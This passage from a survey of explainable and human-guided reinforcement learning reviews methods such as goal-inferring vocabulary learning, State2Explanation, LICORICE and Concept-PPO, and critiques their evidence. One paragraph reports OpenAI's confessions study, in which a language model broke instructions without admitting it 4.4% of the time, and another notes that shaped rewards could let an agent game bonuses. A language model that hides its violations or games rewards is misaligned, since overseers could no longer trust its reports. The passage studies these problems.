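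Fukuchi, Osawa and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Intelligent Agent's Future Motion on Basis of Vocabulary Learning*, addressed this problem by having the program infer the person's goal as well. The fullest account is in a doctoral thesis in Japanese by Yosuke Fukuchi (福地, 2023), *AIエージェントの挙動に関する共通認識の構築に向けた人とのコミュニケーションモデルの研究*. The program learns two things together: f(u | τ), the probability that word u describes movement τ, and M(g), the probability that the person's goal is g. It learns the words by minimising

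L = −[ Σ M(g) E(g | τ) ] log f(u | τ)

where the sum runs over all possible goals. E(g | τ) measures how well the movement suits goal g, based on the reward it would earn if g were the goal. The expression in square brackets is a weight. The larger it is, the more strongly the program links the word it has just heard to the movement it has just seen.

Suppose the rocket flies right while the teacher calls "left", and E is 0.05 for the left pad, 0.15 for the centre and 0.8 for the right. If the program assumes that the teacher shares the rocket's goal, the right pad, the weight is 0.8 and the program learns the wrong meaning of "left". If it assigns a probability of 0.9 to her wanting the left pad and 0.1 to her wanting the centre, the weight is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.06, so it learns almost nothing from this moment.

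Conversely, when the rocket's movement matches the teacher's word according to f, the program treats the goals that reward this movement as more likely. Learning f and learning the goals thus depend on each other, much as in Grizou's method, and training both at once proved unstable. Fukuchi therefore had the program first sort the episodes into three groups by their patterns of instructions, without knowing which group belonged to which pad. The program then trained a separate vocabulary for each of the six ways of matching groups to pads, and kept the one in which words and goals fitted together best.

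Each of 100 runs compared the right match with five wrong ones, and the right match scored better in 97% of comparisons. Even if every error fell in a different run, the right match won all five comparisons in at least 85 runs. Given the right match, the vocabulary agreed with one learned from a known, shared goal on 87% of a well-trained agent's movements and 70% of a poorly trained agent's. When the program wrongly assumed a shared goal, agreement fell to 52% for the well-trained agent and 30% for the poorly trained one.

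The thesis also contains a much larger test. Fukuchi recruited 100 participants online and excluded 14 who failed a comprehension quiz. In each of 20 episodes, the other 86 watched part of a flight and predicted where the rocket would land five seconds later. Three of the four groups saw a bar chart of the probability of each word, which avoids the ambiguity of IBE's averages.

| Explanation shown | Participants | Average error |
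|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary learned while inferring the person's goal | 18 | 0.172 |
| Vocabulary learned from a known, shared goal | 20 | 0.176 |
| None | 26 | 0.260 |
| Vocabulary learned by wrongly assuming a shared goal | 22 | 0.346 |

The possible answers were 0.2 apart on this scale. Good explanations reduced the average error by about a third, and explanations based on the wrong assumption increased it by about a third. All the differences were statistically significant except the one between the top two groups. The effect sizes suggest that the tests treated each person's 20 predictions as independent, which would make the results look more certain than they are. This is still far better evidence than the 2017 experiment offered.

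This result is evidence only about explanation, because the agent learned to fly from rewards alone. A simple rule again generated the instructions. The program was also given the three possible goals in advance, but Fukuchi points out that real users may want something else.

### Descriptions that speed up learning

Other researchers have tested the half of the idea that IBE did not. In *HIGhER* (2019), Cideron, Seurin and colleagues trained an agent to follow instructions like "Fetch a tiny light blue ball" in a small grid world containing ten objects. The agent got a reward only for picking up an object that matched the instruction.

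Whenever the agent succeeded, the program stored the instruction with the final state, and used these pairs to train a network that writes an instruction for any final state. When the agent failed, the network described what the agent had done instead. If the agent had picked up a large green key, for example, the program stored the attempt a second time as a success at "fetch a large green key". IBE has to assume that a high reward means the agent followed its instructions, but here this is true by definition, because the agent is rewarded for following the instruction.

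Without these descriptions, the agent's success rate reached only 10% after five million steps. An agent with perfect descriptions soon picked the right object about 40% of the time, and the agent with learned descriptions came close.

Inaccurate descriptions still helped the agent learn. In a separate test, Cideron and colleagues replaced each of the four attributes in an object's description with a wrong one with 50% probability. The agent still performed 80% as well as with perfect descriptions, although only about 6% of the altered descriptions (0.5⁴) would have had all four attributes right. A person who relied on them to learn what the agent had done would nearly always be misinformed about at least one attribute. Faster learning is therefore poor evidence that the same descriptions would make good explanations.

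Robots can now get these descriptions without a teacher. In *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) showed videos of a robot's failed attempts to a pretrained vision-language model. If the robot was supposed to put a green container in a bowl but put a roll of tape there, the model could relabel the attempt "put the tape in the bowl". To keep the model from inventing successes, the researchers gave it a list of the objects in the scene and let it answer that the robot had done nothing meaningful. A second query scored each attempt against the new instruction and could return "unsure".

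In simulation, the robot matched the final performance of GRPO, a standard algorithm, in about a fifth as many attempts. On a real robot arm, success rose from 0% to 56% within 160 attempts, compared with 22% for GRPO. The labels are readable descriptions of past behaviour, but Xu and colleagues used them for training and did not test them as explanations.

Training can also remove the instructions that would help describe the agent's behaviour. In *CoachSI* (2026), a coach guides a robot through a task with a series of instructions. *CoachSI* keeps the successful attempts but replaces every instruction with the name of the whole task, so the robot learns to do the task without them, as in advice distillation.

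### Reporting whether the agent followed the advice

A teacher may also want to know whether her advice made any difference. If the agent succeeds after receiving her advice, she may assume the advice was the reason. Verma, Kharkwal and Kambhampati (2022), in *Advice Conformance Verification by Reinforcement Learning agents for Human-in-the-Loop*, argue that the agent should show the teacher how much of her advice it used and which parts it rejected.

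Their agent learns from a shaped reward with an adjustable weight:

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + z(s) F(s)

R is the task reward, F(s) is how much the teacher likes state s, and z(s) is a weight the agent learns. The agent can reduce z(s) where the teacher's advice hinders the task.

To find out what she likes, the program shows her pairs of images of states, as in a knockout tournament. Suppose she prefers posture A to B, C to D, and then A to C. The program arranges the results in a "preference tree" with A at the top, B and C below it, and D below C. It can then calculate rewards from the tree. B and D, which won no comparisons, get −1. For every other posture, the program takes the reward of each posture directly below it, adds the number of rounds separating the two, and averages the results. This gives C a reward of −1 + 1 = 0 and A a reward of ½[(−1 + 2) + (0 + 1)] = 1.

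The program then repeats the tournament with the same starting pairs, but uses the agent's shaped reward R′ to pick the winners. If the resulting tree differs from the teacher's, the agent has departed from her advice.

Verma and colleagues tested this on a simulated humanoid that was learning to walk. In one case, the teacher advised the agent to prefer standing upright, which doesn't fit the reward for walking. The agent learned to walk almost optimally, but its tree ranked bent postures above straight ones, which showed that it had not taken the advice. A teacher who saw only its score might have thought that it had.

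In the other case, the advice matched the task's reward exactly, and the two trees matched each other. Verma and colleagues took this as a sign that the trees correctly identify an agent that is using its advice. But when F equals R, an agent that ignores the advice (z = 0) also has a shaped reward of R and produces the same tree. Matching trees therefore show that the agent's preferences agree with the teacher's, but not that her advice influenced them. To show influence, someone would have to train the agent again without the advice.

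The trees also describe the agent's behaviour only indirectly, through the reward it learns from. A badly trained agent could still fall over even if its shaped reward favours upright postures.

Twenty people looked at the two trees from the standing case. All of them recognised that the trees represented different preferences, and 85% agreed that the agent's tree represented a preference for bent postures. Nobody saw a pair of matching trees, so the study can't rule out that people would have called any two trees different. The second question was also leading, because it asked whether the tree preferred a "bent posture".

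Language models can produce a similar report in words. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that, when asked after an answer, lists the instructions it should have followed and states whether it followed each one. A separate training reward depended only on the report's honesty, so admitting a violation did not reduce the model's reward. In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction without reporting it 4.4% of the time on average.

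A confession can cover each instruction separately and needs no tournament. But a preference tree comes directly from the reward that trains the agent, whereas a confession is more text from the same model. OpenAI found that most of the violations that confessions missed came from genuine confusion, for instance about an ambiguous instruction. A model that misunderstands an instruction can mistakenly report that it followed it.

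## Explanations in words that train the agent and inform its user

The systems in the previous section mostly used words either to inform people or to train an agent. Das and colleagues tested both uses in one system, State2Explanation. A model pairs each of the agent's moves with a sentence that gives a reason for it. During training, the sentence determines whether the move earns an extra reward. After training, people can read the same kind of sentence to learn why a move was good.

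The inspiration was the protégé effect, a finding in psychology that people learn material better by explaining it to someone else. The parallel is loose, because the agent learns from explanations supplied by a separate model instead of producing its own.

### What counts as a concept

Das and colleagues build their sentences from concepts, which must use the terms of the task, bear on the goal and apply to many situations. In chess, "king safety" qualifies. "Knight in A4" doesn't, because by itself it has no connection with winning. A list of where every piece stands doesn't qualify either, because it fits only one position.

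They tested the system on two games. In one, Connect 4, players take turns dropping tokens into seven columns and try to get four in a row. The concepts are winning, blocking the opponent's win, taking the centre, making three in a row, and making three in a row that the opponent has already blocked. A template turns them into sentences such as "Play column 6 because it blocks the opponent from a win". Nearly half of the labelled moves had no concept and are called generic in the template. The definition also leaves out moves that only prepare a later gain, such as advancing a pawn in chess to capture a rook two moves later.

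In Lunar Lander, the concepts cover moving closer to the centre, slowing down, reducing tilt, touching the ground with either leg, saving either kind of fuel, and landing.

Das and colleagues wrote rules that detect the concepts automatically, for example by checking whether a token blocks an opponent's row of three, so no teacher spoke to the agent. The Lunar Lander concepts came from the game's reward function. The words therefore contain expert knowledge, but the experiments don't show that the system could learn from the way people talk. For tasks without such rules, Das and colleagues suggest crowdsourcing the concepts or asking people to think aloud.

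### Matching a move with a sentence

State2Explanation uses a joint embedding, which represents moves and sentences as points in the same space. One neural network turns the board before and after a move into a list of 16 numbers, and another turns a sentence into 16 numbers. (Lunar Lander uses eight.) Training places each move close to its correct sentence and far from the wrong ones, by minimising

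L = (1/N) Σ (‖sᵢ − eᵢ‖ − yᵢ)²

Here ‖sᵢ − eᵢ‖ is the distance between the move and the sentence in example i, N is the number of examples, and yᵢ is 0 if the sentence is correct and 1 if it is wrong. A distance of 0.2 adds 0.04 to the sum for a correct sentence and 0.64 for a wrong one. Das and colleagues describe this as maximising the distance to wrong sentences, but a wrong sentence adds nothing to the sum at a distance of 1 and adds 0.25 at a distance of 1.5.

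The examples came from an agent that already played expertly. The Connect 4 dataset has almost three million examples because each of its 327,638 moves appears once with its correct sentence and once with each of the eight wrong ones.

To explain a new move, the program picks the nearest existing sentence rather than composing one, and it has only nine reasons to choose from in Connect 4 and 13 in Lunar Lander. On test data, it picked the correct reason about 88% of the time in Connect 4 and almost always in Lunar Lander. In Connect 4, it had the most trouble recognising blocked wins and blocked rows of three.

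### From a reason to a reward

During training, the program looks up a bonus for each concept in the model's sentence. In Connect 4, the bonus is 10 for a win, 5 for blocking the opponent's win, and 1 for taking the centre or making an open row of three. A blocked row of three or a generic move earns nothing. Das and colleagues chose these values by trying different settings.

Attaching a reason to every bonus makes reward shaping easier to inspect. Someone reading a log could see that a move earned 5 points for blocking, not just that it earned 5 points. But the agent's learned values still combine all the bonuses. The Connect 4 bonuses also lack the potential-based form that Ng and colleagues proved leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Tokens stay where they fall, so the agent can't collect the same bonus in an endless loop, but it might still learn to delay a win to make more rows of three.

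The agent learned with MuZero, an algorithm that plans ahead using its own model of the game. In Connect 4, it needed about 200,000 fewer training samples with the bonuses than without them to reach a similar win rate. Although 13.9% of the sentences retrieved during this training were wrong, the agent learned about as fast as one whose bonuses came directly from the experts' rules.

That saving leaves out the work of first training an expert agent, whose moves were used to train the embedding. The method would make more sense if the examples came from human games, or if one embedding could help train many agents.

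The Lunar Lander result is weaker. The agent did as well as one trained with the game's standard reward function, but the concepts and their values came from that function. Since the embedding nearly always picked the right sentence, the two agents received almost the same rewards. Das and colleagues did not test a Lunar Lander agent without shaping, so this comparison can't show that the explanations sped up learning.

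### What people learned from the sentences

In the Connect 4 study, 75 novices played three scored games, watched an expert agent play three games, and then played three more scored games. In a similar study of Lunar Lander, 105 participants watched one game. Each row of the table gives the average change in score per action for a group of 15 people per game.

| Shown while watching | Connect 4 | Lunar Lander |
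|---|---|---|
| No explanation | −0.039 | −0.051 |
| The action | −0.041 | −0.049 |
| The action and its estimated value | −0.104 | −0.067 |
| Concepts chosen by the experts' rules | 0.256 | not tested |
| Concepts chosen by State2Explanation | 0.215 | −0.043 |
| The same, grouped over time | not tested | 0.100 |
| The same, filtered | not tested | 0.034 |
| The same, filtered and grouped | not tested | 0.156 |

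In Connect 4, people who saw the system's concepts improved significantly more than those who saw no explanation, only the action, or its value. In Lunar Lander, the plain sentences did not help. This may be because all but 809 of the 323,507 labelled moves in the training data had the same three reasons: the lander gets closer to the centre, slows down and tilts less. Even "do nothing" came with these reasons, so the sentences hardly distinguished one step from the next.

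Filtering removes reasons that are not urgent. For example, a filtered explanation mentions the lander's position only when its horizontal offset from the centre exceeds 0.15, the point at which a trained agent began firing its left engine to correct its course. Grouping combines a repeated pattern into one sentence, for example that the lander will alternate its side engines for the next four steps to reduce tilt. Only the two together produced a significant improvement over no explanation. An expert chose the filter's thresholds by studying the agent's flights, so the filtered sentences contain some information about this agent's behaviour that the plain ones lack.

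The score favours the explanations because it uses the same rewards that the concepts describe. Someone who reads about blocking and then blocks more often will score higher even if she doesn't win more games. The studies also measured how well people played and didn't ask them to predict the agent's moves. Participants didn't know that the expert player was a program. The results are good evidence that people can learn a game from such sentences, but little evidence that people understood the agent. Participants' own impressions don't help in judging the explanations either, because people in every group tended to agree that their play had improved.

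State2Explanation's explanations depend only on the board and the move, so it would give the same reason for a beginner's accidental block of a row of three as for an expert's deliberate one. Ye, Milani and colleagues (2024) point out in *LICORICE* that the policy in State2Explanation is not a strict function of its concepts. The bonus for blocking may well have taught the agent to block, but the State2Explanation experiment only compared agents given all the bonuses with agents given none.

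### Advice to Mario in ordinary sentences

Advice in people's own words is less structured than a template. In *Learning From Explanations Using Sentiment and Advice in RL*, Krening, Harrison and colleagues (2017) asked five people to explain how to play a version of Mario Bros. in which Mario runs and jumps past enemies and chasms. They talked about objects, in sentences like "jump on enemies", but didn't say where the enemy should be when Mario jumps. None of them gave a distance or a speed.

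The algorithm fills this gap by trial and error. It keeps a separate table of values for each type of object, with an entry for each position of the object relative to Mario. Advice gives the recommended action a temporary value of 2,000, and a warning gives the action it warns against −2,000. The agent follows the advice a set number of times in each position, such as 25, while it learns the real values, and then drops the temporary ones.

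Krening and colleagues illustrate this with a coin and an enemy on the screen at once. The teacher has recommended walking right for coins and jumping right for enemies, and has warned against moving left near coins and walking right into enemies. The agent adds up the values for both objects.

| Action | Initial value (coin + enemy) | Learned value (coin + enemy) |
|---|---|---|
| Jump right | 0 + 2,000 = 2,000 | 10 + 50 = 60 |
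| Walk right | 2,000 − 2,000 = 0 | 10 − 50 = −40 |
| Move left | −2,000 + 0 = −2,000 | −1 + 0 = −1 |

At first, the agent ranks moving left last, because the teacher's warning about coins counts as much as her warning about enemies. With experience, it reverses the order of the last two actions, because running into an enemy is much worse than missing a coin.

To tell advice from warnings, the researchers used sentiment analysis, which classifies text as positive or negative. Their software was trained on film reviews, so Mario's violent vocabulary led to errors, such as classifying the advice "If you see a shell shooting at you, jump to avoid it" as negative. The researchers therefore split negative sentences into clauses and treated a sentence as advice if at least half of its clauses were not negative. This raised accuracy from 56% to 83% for free explanations, and from 50% to 86% when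 they prompted people to name one action for each object.

Prompting produced more usable sentences, but nearly all of them recommended jumping, and Mario eventually loses if he only jumps on the spot. Krening and colleagues suspect that people were too busy fitting their advice into the required form. The quality of the advice recovered somewhat in a written survey that listed the objects and actions.

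After 400 trials, an agent with the best participant's advice fell into chasms about 16% of the time, compared with 34% for an agent without advice. An agent that received deliberately terrible advice soon caught up with the unadvised one. Mediocre advice was sometimes harder to overcome, because it earned enough reward to look acceptable. All of these agents learned from the survey answers, so the study did not test the full process of turning free speech into behaviour.

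The study did not test explanations for users, but its tables could provide good ones. One table shows that jumping quickly to the right works when a Goomba, a walking enemy, is at a medium distance to the right, and fails when it is directly overhead. The table thus adds conditions that the teacher left out. Many participants also gave reasons for their advice, such as jumping on an enemy "so you do not lose a life". The algorithm ignored these reasons, though they would have been especially useful for explanation. Krening and colleagues propose turning them into rewards in future work.

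### Reasons collected from human players

In *Automated Rationale Generation* (2019), Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues built their system around the reasons people gave for their actions in Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a road and then a river full of floating logs. A program learned to produce rationales, humanlike reasons for an action that need not describe how the agent computed it. The approach goes back to *Rationalization* (2017), which proposed explaining an agent's behaviour as if a human had performed it. According to *Human-centered Explainable AI* (2020), that first phase drew on only 225 pairs of actions and reasons from 12 players and used grammar rules to generate similar sentences for training.

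In the 2019 study, 60 people played Frogger and explained their moves aloud. The game paused for ten seconds after each move, software transcribed the explanation, and the player could correct the text. This produced over 2,000 examples. A neural network of the kind used for translation then learned to generate a sentence from a description of the board, the frog's position, its latest move and its remaining lives.

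One version of the network received only the seven-by-seven area around the frog as input. After a move to the right, its explanation mentioned cars in front and to the left. The other version received the whole board, and its explanation described the same move as a way to get closer to the centre and have more time to react.

In the first test, 128 people watched five moves and saw three rationales for each: one from the network, one picked at random from the players' explanations, and one that three researchers had chosen as the best human explanation. They rated how far each rationale inspired confidence, seemed human, justified the move and helped them understand it. On all four measures, the network's rationales beat the random ones, a weak baseline, but the best human explanations scored higher. In a second test with 65 people, 48 had more confidence in an agent with whole-board rationales,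 while 15 preferred the narrower version. The results were similar when the researchers asked which kind of rationale participants would want from a robot that had made a mistake or done something unexpected.

Ehsan and colleagues acknowledge that a rationale need not reveal the agent's real decision process. Their network receives the board and the move, but not the values that led the agent to choose that move. If one agent moves right to avoid a car and another always moves right at that point, both get the same rationale.

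The problem is clearest in the version people preferred, in which the network sees the whole board. Ehsan and colleagues found that a Q-learning agent can play Frogger well while seeing only a limited area around the frog, so this network could explain such an agent's move by referring to a log the agent can't see. Participants liked the detailed rationales because they seemed to show planning, and one expected that knowing the agent's plans would help catch mistakes in advance. But the network has no access to any such plan. Human players made the moves in the study, so the ratings are evidence that the rationales were plausible, but don't show that anyone understood an agent better.

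These rationales played no part in training the agent. *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure* (2021) connects explanation and training more closely, by training agents to predict explanations in words while they learn a task. This helped them learn causal structure and relations between objects, both of which are usually difficult for agents. A plausible reason is that an agent has to keep track of a relation to predict a sentence about it. But the agent could still base its action on something else, so a correct explanation doesn't prove that it acted for that reason.

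### Language models as interpreters of advice

Early systems that used language to guide learning accepted only limited instructions. *Using Natural Language for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), as described by Das and colleagues, turned instructions into potential-based bonuses for the game Montezuma's Revenge. Large language models now let systems use free-form comments.

In *From Words To Rewards*, Martín-Urcelay, Krause and Ramponi (2026) recruited 26 people to guide an agent across a grid along a path that only the people could see. After each attempt, a person wrote a comment such as "Go above the clock". A language model then used the comment, the agent's route and the positions of landmarks like the clock to label individual squares as good (1) or bad (0).

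The model first classifies the comment as either evaluating a past step or suggesting a new one. A comment like "to the left of the lamp is good" could be either. The algorithm in Sophie's Kitchen did not include this classification.

The agent keeps a running estimate for each square, starting at 0.5. With the starting distribution that the researchers chose, the estimate is

(0.5 + good labels) / (1 + all labels)

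One good label raises it to 0.75, and one bad label lowers it to 0.25. The agent then plans the ten-step route with the highest total.

Each experiment had four rounds of feedback. When people had instructions on how to phrase their comments, the agent came closer to the target path than agents that learned from the overall sentiment of a comment or from choices between two routes. In early rounds, it even outperformed an agent that received the true reward for every square it had visited. A comment can point to a good square the agent has never tried, which a reward for visited squares can't do. People without instructions sometimes referred to things the language model had no information about, such as the grey line marking the path.

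Martín-Urcelay and colleagues measured the agent's errors, not what people understood about it, but the grid version would allow explanations that someone could check. If the agent passes above the clock, a program could cite the comment that led to a good label there, then delete the label and test whether the planned route changes.

Another approach has a language model write the reward function as code. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes Eureka, which revises this code after reading summaries of the agent's training. An engineer can read the code, but it shows only what the agent was supposed to learn, which may differ from what it learned. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues also object that people find it easier to criticise a result than to specify a goal precisely in advance.

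The advice can also come from the language model itself. In *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a model suggests better actions and assigns rewards at critical points. It also gives reasons for its suggestions, but these explain the agent's behaviour only if the agent adopted the advice. In *LLM-Enhanced Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-in-the-Loop Calibration for Real-Time Optimal Power Flow* (2026), a language model scores how well a power grid's operation meets constraints stated in words, and the score becomes part of the reward. Experts correct doubtful scores before the agent learns from them, because a wrong score could keep distorting its training. State2Explanation had no such check, and its errors did little harm in Connect 4, but errors could do much more harm on a power grid.

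### Policies that have to use named concepts

In nearly all the systems above, the agent could choose its actions without using the words that describe them. Ye and colleagues rule this out in *LICORICE* by building the policy in two stages:

π(s) = f(g(s))

The network g turns an image into concepts, such as whether a door is open, and the network f uses only those concepts to choose an action. This design is a concept bottleneck, like the one in the robot that first had to output "patterned: yes" or "patterned: no".

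The main obstacle is the number of labels. An earlier system of this kind used between one million and 15 million concept labels per task. *LICORICE* reduces the number by alternating between learning concepts and learning to act, so that the labels cover situations the agent encounters as it improves. It also avoids labelling long runs of nearly identical images. Several copies of the concept network classify each image, and the program requests labels for the images on which they disagree most. If three of five copies output "open" and two output "closed", the disagreement is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4.

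With these measures, the agent achieved close to the maximum reward in five simulated tasks. It needed at most 500 labels in each of three simple tasks, 3,000 in the video game Boxing and 5,000 in Pong. The labels came from the programs that ran the tasks, standing in for perfect human annotators. When GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, supplied the labels instead, the agent reached 83% and 88% of the maximum reward in two of the simple tasks, but less than 25% in the other three tasks.

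Correcting a concept can change what the agent does. In one example, changing only the concept for whether the door was open led the agent to choose the right action. When Ye and colleagues added random errors to the concepts, the reward fell, and it recovered as they restored the true values. This is direct evidence that the agent's decisions depend on the concepts. The sentences in State2Explanation and the Frogger rationales can't provide such evidence. But Ye and colleagues simulated the corrections and did not test whether the concepts helped people understand the agent.

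Another drawback is that the concepts explain only part of a decision. Many of them are plain facts, such as the positions of objects in Pong, which resemble the "Knight in A4" that Das and colleagues rejected. The network f, which turns these facts into an action, is still opaque. A user can learn that the agent acted on a closed door, but not why it responded with that action. Almudévar and colleagues warned that a concept unit can also carry information irrelevant to its concept, and they propose a training penalty to remove it.

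Someone also has to choose the concepts. Raman, Milani and Fang (2026), in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, automate this choice from a list of candidates. A set of concepts is poor if it makes two states look the same when their actions have different values. The error ε is the largest such difference:

ε = max |Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a)|

The maximum runs over all actions and all pairs of states that the concepts can't distinguish. Suppose the sorting robot is holding an object over zone 1 and knows the positions of its hands. Placing a plain object there is worth +1, and placing a patterned one is worth −1. If the robot's only concept for objects is "red", it can't distinguish a plain red cup from a striped red one, so ε is at least 2. If its only concept is "patterned" instead, it groups together only objects that belong in the same zone, so ε is 0.

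Raman and colleagues show that the policy loses at most 2ε / (1 − γ)² in expected return. With a discount factor of 0.9, that is 200ε, so the guarantee is useful only when ε is very small. In their experiments, the method recovered concept sets chosen by hand and matched or exceeded their performance. It also made corrections to the concepts more effective. But the method needs estimates of the action values, which in practice come from an agent that has already learned the task, so the readable version depends on an earlier, opaque one, as in State2Explanation.

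An agent can also depend on a concept that means nothing to a person. *Prism* (2026) tests a concept bottleneck in the board game Go by switching off one concept at a time and playing random moves wherever it applied. One concept is labelled only C16, so a player can't tell from the label what it stands for. It was active in 15.4% of positions, and switching it off cut the agent's win rate against the program GnuGo from 100% to 51.8%.

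Strict bottlenecks also make the agent vulnerable to wrong labels, because every decision depends on those labels. *CDE* avoids this by using a vision-language model's output only as imperfect training data, not as a direct input to the policy. The agent can then learn well even when some labels are wrong, but a person can no longer assume that changing a concept will change the action.

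## Showing the agent where to look

A teacher can also show an agent what matters by pointing to it. If a car is learning to drive from camera images, a teacher can label braking "good" and also draw a box around the stop sign. Without the box, the car has to work out which part of the image made braking right, and it may wrongly pick a parked van.

An attention map, or saliency map, is meant to show which parts of an image a decision depends on. Researchers usually compute these maps from a trained agent to explain its decisions. A human teacher can instead supply a map as a training signal, but that map explains the agent only if the trained agent depends on the regions the teacher marked.

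### Blurring what doesn't matter

In *Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Guan, Verma and colleagues (2020) built EXPAND, a system based on this kind of pointing. Every few episodes, the program replays one of the agent's recent attempts, and the trainer labels actions as good or bad and marks the objects that mattered. An object detector draws boxes around objects and tracks them from frame to frame, so the trainer often only has to remove the irrelevant boxes.

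The labels change the agent's action values. If the trainer calls action a good but the agent values another action more, the loss is the gap between them:

L(good) = max Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a)

If she calls the agent's favourite action bad, the loss is

L(bad) = Q(s, a) − [ max Q(s, a′) − 0.05 ]

where the maximum now runs over the other actions. Suppose the car values accelerating at 0.8 and braking at 0.6. Calling braking good gives a loss of 0.2. Calling accelerating bad gives a loss of 0.8 − 0.55 = 0.25, and training continues to push until accelerating is worth at least 0.05 less than braking. Like Advise, this treats a label as a verdict on the action itself, although the virtual dog's trainers judged actions against the dog's earlier behaviour.

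To use the boxes, the program makes five copies of the image and blurs everything outside the boxes to a different degree in each. It applies the trainer's label to the copies too. It also adds a penalty for any change in the action values, averaged over all copies and actions:

L(invariance) = average of | Q(s, a) − Q(s̃, a) |

Here s̃ is a blurred copy. If braking is worth 0.6 in the original image and 0.3 once the van is blurred, the difference is 0.3, and training reduces it by making the car indifferent to the van. The total feedback loss is the label loss plus 0.1 times the invariance loss, and the agent still learns from the task's reward as usual. (One published formula has the mask the wrong way round and would blur the stop sign, but the text describes the method correctly.)

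Guan and colleagues tested EXPAND on a taxi game and four Atari games, mostly with a program supplying the labels and boxes. In the taxi game and Pong, the agent learned a near-optimal policy with 35% fewer samples than agents that learned from labels without boxes. In the driving game Enduro, it consistently scored over 60 after 80,000 samples, while an agent based on TAMER needed 120,000. In the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, adding boxes to the labels brought no advantage.

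Three graduate students then trained agents on Enduro for at most 30 minutes per run. They gave an average of 2,026 labels with boxes and 2,405 without, so adding the boxes took little time. The agents trained with boxes did significantly better, though each method had only three runs.

A more obvious way to use the boxes is to compute the agent's own attention map during training and penalise the agent when the map differs from the boxes. Guan and colleagues tried this, and the agent didn't learn a usable policy in any of the five tasks. They suspect that matching the map conflicted with seeking reward. Blurring or cropping images without regard to the boxes didn't help either, and made some results worse.

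EXPAND trains the agent to keep its action values the same when anything outside the trainer's boxes is blurred. Anyone can check whether it does by blurring the van and seeing whether the values change. But the boxes teach the agent only what to ignore. If the trainer marks both a stop sign and a pedestrian, an agent that responds to the sign alone incurs no invariance penalty. The penalty also applies only to images the trainer has judged.

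### Concept-PPO, a policy that colours in its reasons

*Learning to Explain* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains the attention map directly and makes it assign a concept to each marked region. Its system, Concept-PPO, builds on PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

People first mark the important regions in a small set of game frames and label each region with a concept, such as "ball" or "opponent". Marking every frame would be impractical, because the agent produces new frames throughout training and consecutive ones hardly differ. The researchers therefore train a separate network, the attention guider, on the marked frames to predict what people would have marked in any new frame.

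The agent's own network divides the image into small squares called patches. A 210 by 160 pixel Atari image can give 336 patches of 10 by 10 pixels. A masking module assigns each patch p a number m(p) between 0 and 1 and multiplies the patch's signal by it, which weakens the signal from irrelevant patches. A second module compares the patches with the concepts and fills in a concept matrix, in which α(p, c) is close to 1 if patch p shows concept c. Colouring each patch by its concept turns this matrix into the explanation that users see.

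The attention guider corrects both modules through an explanation loss:

L_expl = ‖m − m_guide‖² + λ ‖α − α_guide‖²

The second term counts only patches that the mask lets through. If the guider marks a patch as "ball" with a 1 and the agent's network gives it 0.7, that entry adds 0.09λ. The agent minimises this loss together with its ordinary reinforcement learning loss:

L = L_rl + ψ L_expl

A larger ψ gives more importance to matching the human markings.

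To choose an action, the network averages each concept's scores over the whole image, which gives the concept a weight w(c), and adds up the concepts' contributions:

w(c) = (1/336) Σₚ α(p, c)

score of action i = Σ w(c) β(c, i)

The number β(c, i) measures how strongly concept c favours action i, and it is the same for every image. Ji and colleagues argue that the concept weights are therefore a faithful explanation. The action scores are a weighted sum over concepts, so raising the weight of "ball" moves the policy towards what the agent would do if it considered only the ball.

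The arithmetic is correct, and as in a concept bottleneck, the image can influence the action only through these weights. However, the weights don't record where a concept appears on the screen. Suppose the ball in Pong fills exactly one patch and the concept matrix matches the human markings perfectly. The ball then adds 1/336 to the ball concept's weight whether it is at the top of the screen or the bottom. Since β is fixed, this contribution favours the same paddle movement in both cases, although the paddle has to go up in one and down in the other.

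Yet Concept-PPO averaged 20.2 points in Pong, where the maximum is 21. It can hardly have done so if its matrix matched the markings exactly, so the scores in the matrix must also carry information about position. For example, the ball's patch might get 0.99 near the top and 0.91 near the bottom. A user would see a correctly coloured ball both times and miss the difference that determined the agent's move. Almudévar and colleagues described the same kind of leak in concept bottlenecks.

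The paper's two proofs don't close this gap, and both conflict with its own formulas. One states that a fully masked patch gets a score of 0 for every concept. But the published softmax formula makes each patch's scores add up to 1, so with three concepts a fully masked patch gets 1/3 for each. The other proof lowers one concept's weight while holding the rest constant, which is impossible if the weights always add up to 1. A direct test would change a concept by hand and observe the agent's action, as Ye and colleagues did with the open door, but Ji and colleagues report no such test.

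They do report how well the agents played after five million steps of training. The table gives average returns over five test episodes.

| Game | PPO | Concept-PPO | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 20.6 | 20.2 | −2% |
| Seaquest | 438 | 770 | +76% |
| Space Invaders | 1,040 | 1,232 | +18% |
| Enduro | 218 | 336 | +54% |
| Assault | 2,852 | 3,415 | +20% |
| BattleZone | 17,000 | 28,200 | +66% |

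The paper reports an average gain of 20% in the five improved games, but these figures average about 47%. Five episodes is also a small sample, especially in Assault, where the scores varied by around 1,000 points. Ji and colleagues credit the gains to attention guidance, but Concept-PPO also has a different network from the ordinary PPO agent. Without a run in which ψ is zero, we can't tell which of the two caused the gains.

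In the user study, 30 people named the things they considered important in three of the games, then watched videos of the explanations. Ji and colleagues compared what most participants considered important with what most thought the agent was focusing on. The overlap was complete in Pong and Space Invaders and two thirds in BattleZone. On average, about 82% agreed that Concept-PPO had given a concept the right colour. More than 70% preferred its explanations to those of three older methods in Pong and Space Invaders, and more than 80% did in BattleZone.

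These answers show that the explanations are plausible, but the study did not ask participants to predict what the agent would do. Before judging Concept-PPO, participants learned which concepts it had been trained to focus on, which made its pictures easier to interpret. The overlap also partly measures agreement between two groups of people, since one group's markings trained the map and another group judged it. The exception in BattleZone fits this. Three quarters of participants considered the cross hair important, but the annotators had left it out, and only 20% of participants thought the agent was focusing on it.

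### Gaze as a cure for accidental correlations

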